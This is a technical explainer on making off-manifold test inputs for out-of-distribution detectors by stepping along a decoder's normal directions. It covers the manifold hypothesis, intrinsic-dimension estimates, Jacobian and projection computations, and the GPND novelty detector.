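# Generating off-manifold test inputs by moving data along the normal directions of a learned manifold

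## Data manifolds, generative decoders and unfamiliar inputs

Off-manifold test inputs are artificial examples that lie close to real data but are unlike it. One way to make one is to shift a real example, such as a scanned handwritten digit, slightly in a direction in which real digits do not vary. Engineers find this direction with a generative model, a neural network that has learned to produce realistic examples. They can then use the shifted examples to train or test a system that should recognise unfamiliar inputs. The method comes from *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), a short workshop paper that tried it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), two collections of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images.

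### Why a classifier misjudges unfamiliar inputs

A neural classifier with n classes turns each input into n scores that add up to one. Training raises the score of the correct class on every labelled example but barely constrains the scores on other inputs. The classifier's decision boundaries still divide the whole input space into n regions, and each region extends far beyond the examples that shaped it. A digit classifier given a picture of a shoe will therefore label it as one of the ten digits, and which one is largely an accident of training.

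The answer is also often confident. Scores tend to become more extreme with distance from a boundary, so an input that resembles nothing in the training set can lie deep inside a class's region and get a score near one. Vernekar and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found this overconfidence on random patterns and on meaningful images of things outside the known classes. They give object detection in self-driving cars as a case where this matters, because nobody can guarantee what the camera will see.

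One remedy is to train the classifier on examples it should reject. Images of random static are easy to generate but help little, because they are so far from the digits that a boundary almost anywhere in between will separate the two. Examples just outside the data force the boundary closer to it. Following earlier work by Lee and colleagues, Vernekar and colleagues require such examples to lie close to the edge of the data and cover the whole edge. A detector that rejects static may still accept a digit with an odd smear beside it, so testing also requires inputs near the data.

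Covering the edge is the hard part, because a 784-pixel image can be slightly wrong in very many ways. The method narrows them down by making an assumption about the shape of the data.

### The manifold hypothesis

A 28 by 28 grey-scale image is a list of 784 brightness values, so it corresponds to a point in a space with 784 axes. This is the ambient space, and its dimension is D. Very few points in it correspond to recognizable images. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) estimates that of about 10^9,860 possible 64 by 64 grey-scale images, about 10^5,180 are natural images of the kind found in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

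According to the manifold hypothesis, real data concentrate on or near a smooth surface, the data manifold, whose dimension d is much smaller than D. A manifold generalises curves and surfaces to any number of dimensions. Near any point on it, d coordinates are enough to specify a position, and d is called the intrinsic dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives the example of 698 pictures of a sculpted face. Each has 4,096 pixels, but researchers generally hold that the pictures vary in only three ways, two for camera position and one for lighting. If so, they lie on a curved three-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space.

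*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that machine-learning authors use the word "manifold" loosely. A real dataset is not guaranteed to have the smoothness mathematicians require. This matters because the method needs a surface smooth enough to have well-defined normal directions.

Vernekar and colleagues adopt a stronger, multi-class version of the hypothesis, in which each class has its own surface and regions with very little data separate the surfaces. For example, one can imagine deforming any handwritten 2 into any other 2 through a series of acceptable 2s, while the route from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) also allows the surfaces to differ in dimension, and defines the local intrinsic dimension of an image as the dimension of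 the surface it belongs to.

### Evidence for low dimension

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two informal observations that have long supported the hypothesis. The first is that images have close neighbours, because small changes to any image's contrast or brightness produce others very like it. The second is that randomly chosen pixels almost never form a picture.

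The same paper also contains measurements. If data fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like r to the power d, so the spacing of a point's nearest neighbours reveals d. Writing Tⱼ for the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

d̂ = (k − 1) / [log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

In many dimensions, the neighbours lie at similar distances, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. Pope and colleagues averaged such estimates over whole datasets. They checked the procedure on artificial dog pictures made by varying only ten numbers, and got an estimate of about ten.

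A newer approach uses diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. When an image is slightly off the surface, the model's correction points back towards it. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, collected many such corrections around an image and counted the independent directions among them. That count estimates the codimension, D minus d. Subtracting it from D, which is 784 here, gives far higher estimates of the intrinsic dimension than older methods do.

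| Images | D | Estimated d | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 784 | 7–13 | nearest neighbours | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST, digit 1 only | 784 | 7.9–84.7 | eight estimators | Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux |
| MNIST, digit by digit | 784 | 66–120 | diffusion model | Kiani and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST, class by class | 784 | 125–596 | diffusion model | Kiani and colleagues |
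| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | nearest neighbours | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | nearest neighbours | Pope and colleagues |

The dimension estimates differ even for the same digit. For the digit 2, *Analytical Discovery of Manifold with Machine Learning* (2025) gives about 12 dimensions, while Kiani and colleagues give 120.

The low figures may be too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested nearest-neighbour estimators on surfaces of known dimension and found that they underestimate it by a margin that grows steeply as the true dimension rises. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the older image estimates as severely too low. But estimates can also be too high. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that noise raised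 the estimates from every method they tested (none of them based on diffusion), and the highest figure in their range for the digit 1 comes from a method that they suspect counts many tiny, meaningless variations. A fair estimate for a handwritten digit seems to be between ten and a hundred-odd dimensions.

Despite that uncertainty, most directions in MNIST's pixel space lead off the surface, since even a 120-dimensional surface leaves 664 that do. The uncertainty matters more for the generative model, which Vernekar and colleagues gave 8 dimensions for MNIST and 10 for Fashion-MNIST. If the diffusion-based estimates are even roughly right, the model misses most of the ways in which real digits and clothes vary, and the method may treat some of that variation as leading off the surface.

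Image generation offers less direct support. In *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), a network that handled images in patches of 768 values did well at predicting the clean image but failed badly at predicting a noisy quantity that fills the whole space. This would be expected if clean images occupy a thin part of that space, though the result doesn't show how thin.

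### Evidence against a single, thin surface

Pope and colleagues called the hypothesis controversial in 2021, and Schulte and Rügamer described its validity as still debated in 2026. The most serious challenge comes from Guth and colleagues, who measured dimension around individual photographs. They added noise of a chosen strength to an image and ran a denoiser. The denoiser can remove the part of the noise that points off the surface, but it cannot separate noise along the surface from genuine variation, so the amount of noise left over indicates the local dimension.

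On 64 by 64 ImageNet images, the estimated local dimension ranged from low values to nearly the full 4,096, and it changed with the strength of the noise. It was low around pictures of a small object on a blank background and nearly full around pictures of dense texture, where hardly any direction leads away from the data. The measurement is limited at the finest scales, where the rounding of pixel values interferes and the model's construction forces the dimension up to the maximum, but the spread also appears at coarser scales. A digit on a plain background looks more like the favourable, low-dimensional case, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that the method would work on photographs of foliage or gravel.

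A milder objection is that real data lie only near a manifold. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges this for image patches, though its proofs assume they lie exactly on one, and it calls low dimension an "empirical and conjectural premise". A step off the manifold therefore has to be long enough to leave the surrounding region where real data lie.

The evidence for separate surfaces is fairly good for simple images. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) compared one generative model for a whole dataset with a set of smaller training runs, one per class, on the same computing budget. It scored the generated images by FID, which measures distance from real images, so lower is better. Splitting by class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 51.2 to 36.8 on Fashion-MNIST, whereas splitting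 at random made both worse. On photographs of house numbers, though, a random split did at least as well as splitting by class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, splitting by class hurt; Brown and colleagues suspect there were too few images per class. In *3L-D* (2026), a study of low-light photography, clean photographs again had low intrinsic dimension but showed no sign of separate surfaces. This does not contradict the result for digits, because the subsets in *3L-D* differed in light level rather than in subject.

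The manifold hypothesis is hard to confirm directly on real images. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, point out that researchers rarely know the process that generated a realistic dataset, and so cannot check its dimension or curvature. They built image sets by rotating, scaling and shifting known objects so that these properties could be checked. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) develops mathematical certificates for the hypothesis, but its trial on MNIST does not test them. The hypothesis may not hold for other kinds of data. The statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject a smooth, regular surface for the vectors that language models use to represent pieces of text.

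### Encoders, decoders and the learned manifold

Even if the data manifold exists, nobody has an equation for it. A generative model provides a stand-in.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder h compresses an input x into a short list of numbers, the latent code z, and the decoder g expands a code back into an image. Training reduces the difference between x and its reconstruction g(h(x)). As z varies, the decoder's outputs form a surface called the learned manifold, which has at most as many dimensions as z has numbers.

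The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training keeps these distributions close to a standard normal distribution, so that codes sampled from it also decode to plausible images. A conditional VAE also gives the class label to the encoder and the decoder. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns codes into images as a decoder does, and trains it against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones.

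Brown and colleagues prove that a continuous decoder must produce a connected set of outputs if its codes come from a connected set. An ordinary decoder for all ten digits must therefore fill the gaps between digits with images that are neither one digit nor another, and these images become part of the learned manifold. A conditional decoder also takes the label as input, so it can have a separate surface for each digit. Vernekar and colleagues used a conditional VAE for this reason. They consider a conditional GAN equally good, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of a real image takes extra work.

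### The method and its premises

An input is in distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution (OOD) if it does not. It is on-manifold if it lies on the data manifold and off-manifold otherwise. The two distinctions often go together but are not the same. A scanned digit with a speck of dust is slightly off the surface and perfectly ordinary. A digit so misshapen that hardly anyone would write it may lie on the surface, out where the data run thin. Vernekar and colleagues generate OOD examples of that sort too, by decoding unusual codes, but their off-manifold samples come from four steps:

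1. **Encode.** Take a real image x, with its class label, and compute its latent code z = h(x).
2. **Differentiate the decoder.** Work out how each pixel of the output responds to a small change in each number of the code. The resulting matrix, the Jacobian J, gives the directions that stay on the learned manifold.
3. **Pick a normal direction.** Choose at random a vector v of length one at right angles to all of those directions.
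4. **Take a small step.** The new input is x + βv, where β is the step length. Vernekar and colleagues drew β at random between 0.1 and 1.0.

They then trained a classifier to put such inputs in an extra class of their own, and it beat the rival detectors in most of their comparisons. For the method to work in general, and for the reasons its designers had in mind, several things have to be true:

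1. Real inputs of each class lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the ambient space, with sparsely populated gaps between classes.
2. A computer can find the normal directions of the decoder accurately and at a bearable cost.
3. Those directions are also roughly normal to the data manifold, and not just to the model's approximation of it.
4. The step is long enough to leave the data behind and short enough to stay in their neighbourhood.
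5. A direction picked at random from hundreds of candidates is a good one to test.
6. The new input really is out of distribution, rather than a familiar image with a little harmless noise.
7. Practice on such inputs prepares a detector for the unfamiliar inputs it will meet in use, or at least predicts how it will cope with them.

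## Computing tangent and normal directions from a decoder

The second premise is that a computer can find the decoder's normal directions accurately and with a manageable amount of computation. It is the easiest of the seven to check. A trained decoder is in effect one very long equation, so standard software can differentiate it, and linear algebra then gives the normal directions. The premise clearly holds for decoders as small as those of Vernekar and colleagues. Larger decoders need more careful methods, mainly because the normal space of a big image is too large to write out in full.

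### Tangents, normals and the Jacobian

Suppose the decoder g turns a code z into an image, and someone then changes the code by a small amount η. To first order, the new image is

g(z + η) ≈ g(z) + Jη

The Jacobian J has D rows, one per pixel, and d columns, one per latent number. The approximation error shrinks with the square of η, so halving η cuts the error to about a quarter.

The product Jη is a weighted sum of the columns of J, with the entries of η as weights. A small change to only the first latent number moves the image along the first column, and other small changes move it along a mixture of columns. The columns therefore span the tangent space, which is the set of directions in which an image can move while staying on the learned manifold. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) treats the columns as a basis for this space, which requires them to be linearly independent,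 meaning that no latent number merely duplicates the effect of others.

A normal vector v is at right angles to every tangent direction, so vᵀJη must be zero whatever η is. This happens only if

Jᵀv = 0

A normal vector v satisfies Jᵀv = 0, which means its dot product with each column of J is zero. The normal space is therefore the null space of Jᵀ. The equation puts d independent conditions on D unknowns, so the normal space has D − d dimensions. For the MNIST model of Vernekar and colleagues, that is 784 − 8 = 776.

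A step along a normal direction v takes a point farther from the surface than a step of the same length that is partly tangent, because the tangent part only moves the point along the surface. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from g(z) + βv to a nearby surface point g(z + η) is approximately β² + ‖Jη‖², since v and Jη are perpendicular. This is smallest when η is zero, so the nearest surface point is still g(z), at a distance of β. These results hold for small steps, and how small depends on how sharply the surface curves.

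### The recipe in full

Vernekar and colleagues use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the code z = h(x), so the same image always gets the same tangent space. They evaluate J at that z and draw v as a random unit vector from the null space of Jᵀ. The new image is x + βv.

The class label stays fixed during differentiation, so J describes the surface of one class only. For a handwritten 2, v is normal to the surface of 2s. The calculation does not use the location of the surface of 8s, so a step along v could lead towards it.

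A decoder with two latent numbers and three outputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let g(a, b) = (a, b, a² + b²), whose outputs form a bowl, or paraboloid. At the code (1, 0) the decoded point is (1, 0, 1). Differentiating with respect to a gives (1, 0, 2a), and with respect to b gives (0, 1, 2b), so the two tangents there are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0). A normal vector (v₁, v₂, v₃) must satisfy v₁ + 2v₃ = 0 and v₂ = 0. Every solution is a multiple of (−2, 0, 1), which has length √5, so the unit normal is

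v = (−2, 0, 1)/√5 ≈ (−0.894, 0, 0.447)

With a codimension of one, the only remaining choice is the sign. A step of 0.5 leads to

(1, 0, 1) + 0.5v ≈ (0.553, 0, 1.224)

The bowl's height directly below this point is only 0.306, so the point is well off the surface. Its nearest point on the bowl is still (1, 0, 1), exactly 0.5 away. By contrast, a step of 0.5 along the tangent (1, 0, 2) ends at about (1.224, 0, 1.447), only about 0.02 from the bowl.

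The normal is even easier to find if the surface is given by an equation. The bowl consists of the points (x₁, x₂, x₃) for which x₃ − x₁² − x₂² = 0, and the gradient of the left-hand side at (1, 0, 1) is (−2, 0, 1), the same normal as before. Keegan and Ruthotto (2026) use this method in *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* for data that obey known constraints, such as physical laws. They add random noise only in the normal directions, train a generative model on the noisy data, and then move each generated point to the nearest point on the surface. They prove that on a flat surface this recovers the original distribution exactly, because a normal step never changes which surface point is nearest. Finding normals is harder with a decoder, because it provides only tangents, and the normals must be computed from them.

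### Two ways to draw a random normal

The textbook method is a full singular value decomposition (SVD) of the Jacobian, J = USVᵀ. The D columns of U and the d columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in image space and code space respectively. S is zero except for d singular values on its diagonal, each of which gives the distance the image moves when the code moves one unit along the matching column of V. The first d columns of U span the tangent space, and the other D − d columns form a basis for the normal space. To get a random v, one weights those basis vectors by D − d independent draws from a standard Gaussian, adds them, and divides the sum by its length. Every unit vector in the normal space is then equally likely, because the joint distribution of the weights is the same in every direction.

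The alternative is to draw a random vector w in the whole ambient space and subtract its tangent part:

v′ = w − J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀw, then v = v′/‖v′‖

In J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀw, the term Jᵀw contains the dot products of w with the d tangents. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for tangents that have different lengths or are not orthogonal. Multiplying by J turns the corrected weights into an image-sized vector, which is the closest point to w in the tangent space. Subtracting this vector from w leaves v′, which is normal because Jᵀv′ = Jᵀw − JᵀJ(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀw = 0.

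For w = (1, 1, 1) on the bowl, Jᵀw = (3, 1) and JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 5 and 1, so the weights are (0.6, 1). The tangent part of w is (0.6, 1, 1.2), and subtracting it from w leaves (0.4, 0, −0.2). Rescaling this to length one gives (2, 0, −1)/√5, which is the earlier normal with its sign reversed.

If w comes from a standard normal distribution, the two methods give v the same distribution. The second method uses much less memory because it never builds a basis for the normal space. The table shows how many numbers each method stores for one image. Its last column assumes a 224 by 224 colour photograph and a decoder with 256 latent dimensions.

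| Method | Storage grows like | MNIST (D = 784, d = 8) | Photograph (D = 150,528, d = 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SVD | D² | 614,656 | 22.7 billion |
| Projection, storing J | D × d | 6,272 | 38.5 million |
| Projection, without storing J | D | a few times 784 | a few times 150,528 |

At four bytes per number, the full SVD would need about 91 gigabytes of memory for a single photograph, while J would need about 154 megabytes. Either method is fine on MNIST. Computing time grows roughly as D²d for the full SVD and Dd² for the projection.

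Vernekar and colleagues describe their method as "quite expensive" because covering all 776 directions around every training image would require many samples per image. They found that a few were enough. Each extra sample also takes little computation once J is available, since it requires only another w and another subtraction.

The projection removes very little from w, because a random vector in 784 dimensions has on average only 8/784 of its squared length, or about 1%, in any given 8-dimensional tangent space. This casts some doubt on how Vernekar and colleagues explain their report that their perturbations mostly change background pixels, which they attribute to the low variance of the normal directions. Their explanation is partly right. Where an image stays black whatever the code, the rows of J are close to zero, so a change confined to those pixels is automatically normal. But removing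 eight tangent directions can't greatly reduce the change to the digit itself. Even if those directions affected only 150 pixels of pen stroke, those pixels would still typically change by about 97% as much as the background. The changes probably seem to fall on the background because most of an MNIST image is background.

### Jacobian-vector products for larger decoders

Software can multiply by J or Jᵀ without storing either matrix. A Jacobian-vector product, Jη, is the change in the image for one chosen change η in the code. To compute it, the software runs the decoder once and carries η through each layer along with the code. To compute a vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀu, it carries an image-sized vector u back through the layers, which gives d numbers. This is backpropagation, the operation used to train neural networks. Either product takes a small multiple of the computation needed to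 run the decoder once.

Caterini, Pleiss and colleagues (2021), in *Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning*, needed these products to train generative models whose likelihood formula contains JᵀJ. They point out that building J takes either d Jacobian-vector products, one per latent number, or D vector-Jacobian products, one per pixel. For the MNIST decoder, Jacobian-vector products take 8 passes, while ordinary backpropagation, which computes vector-Jacobian products, takes 784, about a hundred times as many.

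If J is too big to store, products with J and Jᵀ are enough to compute the projection. The hard part is finding the weights a that solve (JᵀJ)a = Jᵀw. The conjugate gradient method does this iteratively, multiplying a vector by J and then by Jᵀ at each step. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) recommends it because it needs only these products. In exact arithmetic, the method finishes in at most d steps, and often far fewer are enough.

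Conjugate gradients can fail in practice. When Caterini and colleagues trained on images, the method had not converged even after d steps. They take this as a sign that JᵀJ was close to having no inverse, which would mean that some changes to the code barely altered the image. They suspect that their model's single connected surface was the wrong shape for the data.

Forming JᵀJ causes part of the trouble. Roy, Hauberg and Krämer (2025), in *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers*, explain that this squares the singular values, so methods based on JᵀJ need twice the numerical precision. If the singular values of J range from 1 down to 0.0001, those of JᵀJ range from 1 down to 0.00000001, and single-precision arithmetic, with about seven digits, loses the smallest. Roy and colleagues use an algorithm called LSMR, which multiplies by J and Jᵀ separately to find the weights a that bring Ja as close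 as possible to w. The remainder w − Ja is the normal vector. When J fits in memory, a QR decomposition, which replaces the tangents with perpendicular unit vectors, also avoids the squaring.

Roy and colleagues used the same kind of projection to keep neural networks with up to 50 million parameters within constraints during training. They projected in the space of a network's parameters, which for the largest networks has over 300 times as many dimensions as the space of 224 by 224 colour photographs, so size alone doesn't make the calculation infeasible.

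Even with a better solver, a latent variable that hardly affects the image is a problem. Its column in J counts as a tangent however short it is, so the projection removes that direction completely. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), a study of misleading explanations for classifiers' decisions, handles this by keeping only the columns of U with the largest singular values, as many as the data's intrinsic dimension, and treating the remaining directions as normal. This is more stable, but it requires choosing a cut-off, and plausible estimates of the intrinsic dimension of a handwritten digit differ about tenfold.

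### The gap between an image and its reconstruction

The recipe contains a mismatch. It computes the tangents at g(z), which is on the learned manifold, but takes the step from x, a real image that almost never lies exactly on it. The difference between them is the residual,

e = x − g(h(x))

which contains whatever the decoder fails to reproduce. The new image is therefore g(z) + e + βv.

Adding the normal step βv to a real image x keeps the total displacement from g(z) normal to the learned manifold if z is the best-fitting code, the one that minimises the squared distance ‖x − g(z)‖². At that minimum the gradient with respect to z, −2Jᵀ(x − g(z)), is zero, so the residual e = x − g(z) satisfies Jᵀe = 0 and is itself a normal vector. A random v in hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed e, so the two lengths combine roughly by Pythagoras. With a residual of length 3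 and a step of length 1, for example, the new image would be about 3.2 from the learned manifold, hardly further than the original.

An encoder computes a code in a single pass, without searching for the one that fits best. Training on reconstruction error pushes it towards the code for the nearest point on the surface, as *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders* (2023) explains. But *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) points out that an encoder's architecture may be too limited to express the nearest-point map, and that for some surfaces no nearest point exists. A VAE's training also rewards the encoder for producing codes that follow a standard normal distribution, so reconstruction error isn't the only influence on the code it chooses.

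An encoder that reads off the first two coordinates of its input reconstructs every point on the bowl perfectly, but it can return the wrong code for points off the bowl. For the point (0.553, 0, 1.224), the best-fitting code is (1, 0), but the encoder returns (0.553, 0). The residual is vertical and 0.918 long, while the true distance to the surface is 0.5. The normal at the encoder's code also differs from the normal at the best-fitting code by about 16 degrees.

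An easy test for this problem is whether Jᵀe is close to zero. If it isn't, one can add (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀe to the code, recompute J and e, and repeat, which usually converges if the first code was reasonably good. The update uses the same solver as the projection. Vernekar and colleagues describe no such refinement and use the encoder's mean directly. They could also have avoided the mismatch by stepping from g(z) instead of x, but autoencoder reconstructions tend to be blurry, so a classifier might have learned to reject blur.

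The encoder's Jacobian gives another estimate of the tangent space. In *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012) trained autoencoders to keep the code as insensitive to the input as accurate reconstruction allows. Such a code responds strongly to only a few directions of change in the input, which they interpreted as the tangents. They moved along these tangents to generate new realistic examples, not off-manifold ones. To avoid computing an SVD for every data point, they multiplied random noise by the Jacobian and its transpose. If an encoder sends each input to its best-fitting code, the directions it is insensitive to at a point on the surface are exactly the decoder's normals.

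### Scoring inputs with the same decomposition

*Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues, 2018) used the same split into tangent and normal directions a year before Vernekar and colleagues, but to judge inputs rather than generate them. Its method, GPND, learns from familiar examples without class labels, estimates how probable a new image is, and rejects the image if the probability falls below a threshold.

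GPND encodes the image, computes J and its SVD, and expresses the image in two sets of coordinates, x∥ along the tangents and x⊥ along the normals. It then treats the probability density as a product:

p(x) = p∥(x∥) · p⊥(x⊥)

The tangent factor measures how common the image's position on the surface is. It equals p(z)/|det S|, where p(z) is the density of codes, fitted to the training data, and det S is the product of the d singular values. Dividing by |det S| accounts for the decoder's stretching of the surface, which lowers the density by spreading the same codes over a larger area.

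The normal factor depends only on the distance r from the surface. Pidhorskyi and colleagues record how often each distance occurs in the training data and spread that probability evenly over a sphere of radius r in the normal space. Writing k for D − d,

p⊥(x⊥) ≈ p(r) · Γ(k/2) / (2π^(k/2) · r^(k−1))

The fraction is one divided by the surface area of the sphere, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The 2018 paper prints the exponent of r as k, but the correct exponent is k − 1, as in a later paper from the same group.

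The product formula assumes that the two sets of coordinates are statistically independent. Pidhorskyi and colleagues justify this by treating each image as a point on the surface plus noise that is mostly perpendicular to the surface and unrelated to the position on it. The independence assumption is convenient but doubtful for a learned manifold, because a decoder probably reproduces common styles of handwriting better than rare ones, which would make the distance r depend on the position. Spreading the probability evenly over a sphere also assumes that all normal directions are equally likely.

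An off-manifold sample x + βv should change the normal factor but leave the tangent factor about the same. An on-manifold boundary sample, decoded from an unusual code, does the reverse, so a detector needs both factors to catch both kinds of sample.

Computing J on a graphics card of the time took 20.4 milliseconds for one image, or 0.55 milliseconds per image in batches of 512. The SVD took about 4.0 milliseconds. At the batch rate, finding the tangent directions for all 60,000 MNIST training images would take under five minutes.

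Two later papers build on GPND. In *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Isometric Adversarial Autoencoders* (2022), Almohsen, Keaton and colleagues defined z as the best-fitting code, so the residual is normal to the manifold and has length r. They also trained the decoder to preserve lengths and angles, which makes JᵀJ the identity matrix and |det S| equal to one, so their detector needs no Jacobian when it scores an image. The same property would simplify the sampling recipe, since the projection would become w − JJᵀw, with no matrix inverse. The decoder preserves lengths and angles only approximately, because training encourages this with a penalty. In *Beyond the Known* (2024), Asad, Ullah and colleagues report even better results with a smaller network. Their abstract describes the same linearised surface, but their method section gives no Jacobian formula, so it is hard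 to tell how much the tangent-normal split contributes.

All three groups tested on MNIST by treating one digit as familiar and mixing in other digits as outliers. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector accepts most familiar images and few others. The first row gives the score of a detector that accepts everything, for comparison.

| Detector | 10% outliers | 30% outliers | 50% outliers |
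|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.947 | 0.824 | 0.667 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error only (Pidhorskyi and colleagues) | 0.848 | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| GPND with a VAE (Pidhorskyi and colleagues) | 0.976 | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| GPND (Pidhorskyi and colleagues) | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.939 |
| Length-preserving GPND (Almohsen and colleagues) | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.953 |
| *Beyond the Known* (Asad and colleagues) | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.972 |

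In the first two columns, the plain autoencoder does worse than accepting every input would, which suggests a poorly chosen threshold and makes GPND's advantage look bigger than it is. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and it was about 98% for GPND and 93% for the plain autoencoder. FPR95 was 8–9% for GPND and about 24% for the plain autoencoder. FPR95 rose to 17–19% when a VAE replaced GPND's adversarial autoencoder, which trains against two extra networks that evaluate its codes and images. The choice of generative model therefore matters a good deal, and Vernekar and colleagues used a VAE.

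In an ablation, Pidhorskyi and colleagues also tested the tangent factor alone, the normal factor alone, and the density of codes without the correction for stretching. They found that the correction was essential to the tangent factor and that the full score needed both factors. This supports the idea that distance from the learned manifold carries information about novelty that position along it does not. But the outliers were whole digits of another class, which differ from the familiar digits far more than an input moved a small step in a normal direction does.

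The results are less consistent on colour photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, GPND did well against some sets of unfamiliar images. Against small crops from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, Almohsen and colleagues report an AUROC of only 35.8% for the original GPND, which means it generally rated the unfamiliar images as more normal than the familiar ones. Their own version raised this to 96.0%, but still accepted 61% of the crops at the usual threshold. The original GPND possibly failed because small crops are often smooth, and autoencoders reproduce smooth images well whatever they show. Similarly, Caterini and colleagues' models reconstructed Fashion-MNIST more accurately than MNIST even after training on MNIST, so an unfamiliar image can evidently lie closer to the learned manifold than a familiar one.

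## How well a learned model recovers the true normal directions

The third premise is that the directions normal to the learned manifold are also roughly normal to the data manifold. This would hold exactly for a perfect autoencoder. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* considers one that reconstructs every point of the data manifold without error and whose decoder outputs only points on that manifold. Every column of J is then tangent to the data manifold. Differentiating g(h(x)) = x, which holds everywhere on the manifold, shows that the columns span its whole tangent space. The learned and true tangent spaces are therefore the same, and so are the normal spaces.

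Real autoencoders only come close to this. A small reconstruction error limits errors in position but does little to limit errors in slope. For example, the curve y = 0.01 sin(100x) stays within 0.01 of the horizontal axis but crosses it at 45 degrees. Trained decoders are probably smoother than this curve, but their tangents can still be wrong in several ways.

### Too few or too many latent dimensions

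Suppose that handwritten 1s vary only in slant and stroke thickness. Each image is a point (s, t, u), where s and t are differences from the average slant and thickness, and u measures a kind of smudge that real 1s never have. Real 1s fill part of the plane u = 0, so the true normal is (0, 0, 1).

If a decoder has only one latent number and slant varies more than thickness, the decoder with the smallest squared error reproduces the slant and gives every 1 the average thickness, so g(z) = (z, 0, 0). Its Jacobian is the single column (1, 0, 0), so its normal space contains every vector of the form (0, v₂, v₃), including (0, 1, 0). A step of 0.5 in that direction moves a real 1 from (2, 0.3, 0) to (2, 0.8, 0). The result is a slightly thicker 1, so a classifier trained to reject it would learn to reject real digits.

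Most random steps move the point farther from the true surface. A random unit normal has the form (0, cos θ, sin θ), so a step of length 0.5 along it puts the new point 0.5·|sin θ| from the surface. This distance is more than half the step length in two-thirds of draws.

The odds improve further when there are hundreds of normal directions. Suppose a digit has 120 dimensions, the highest estimate by Kiani and colleagues, and the 8 tangents from the MNIST decoder of Vernekar and colleagues are all correct. Then 112 of that decoder's 776 normal directions are real variation. On average, 14% (112/776) of a random unit normal's squared length lies in those 112 directions, so a step of length β still takes the image about 0.93β off the true surface. For Fashion-MNIST the highest estimate is 596 dimensions, and the same calculation leaves only about 0.49β. Missing dimensions therefore shorten random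 steps off the surface only slightly for digits, but could halve them for some kinds of clothing. They would be a bigger problem for a method that searches for particular normal directions, since the search might settle on one that is actually real variation.

Eight latent dimensions are probably too few for MNIST. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) trained MNIST autoencoders with a range of latent dimensions. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 and at 38 dimensions, and leveled off only at about 150. Their autoencoders had to handle all ten digits, so a decoder that also receives the class label might need fewer dimensions.

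If the decoder has more latent dimensions than the manifold, the extra ones have nothing to represent. In the example of the 1s, a decoder with three latent numbers might learn g(z₁, z₂, z₃) = (z₁, z₂, 0.001z₃). The last column of J is tiny, but the method still treats it as a tangent. Here it points along the only true normal, so the method has no normals left. Training barely constrains such a column, and its direction may change from one training run to the next.

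Extra latent dimensions do much less harm in a high-dimensional space. A decoder with 200 latent dimensions for a 120-dimensional digit manifold loses 80 of the 664 true normals, but the remaining 584 are correct as long as the decoder's tangents include all the true ones. Too many latent dimensions are therefore safer than too few for making off-manifold inputs.

Researchers who want tangent directions prefer to keep fewer of them. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) keeps only the ten dominant ones to allow for approximation errors expected at several stages. That is sensible for training a classifier to ignore movement along the manifold, but when generating off-manifold inputs, it would cause every discarded tangent to be treated as a normal direction.

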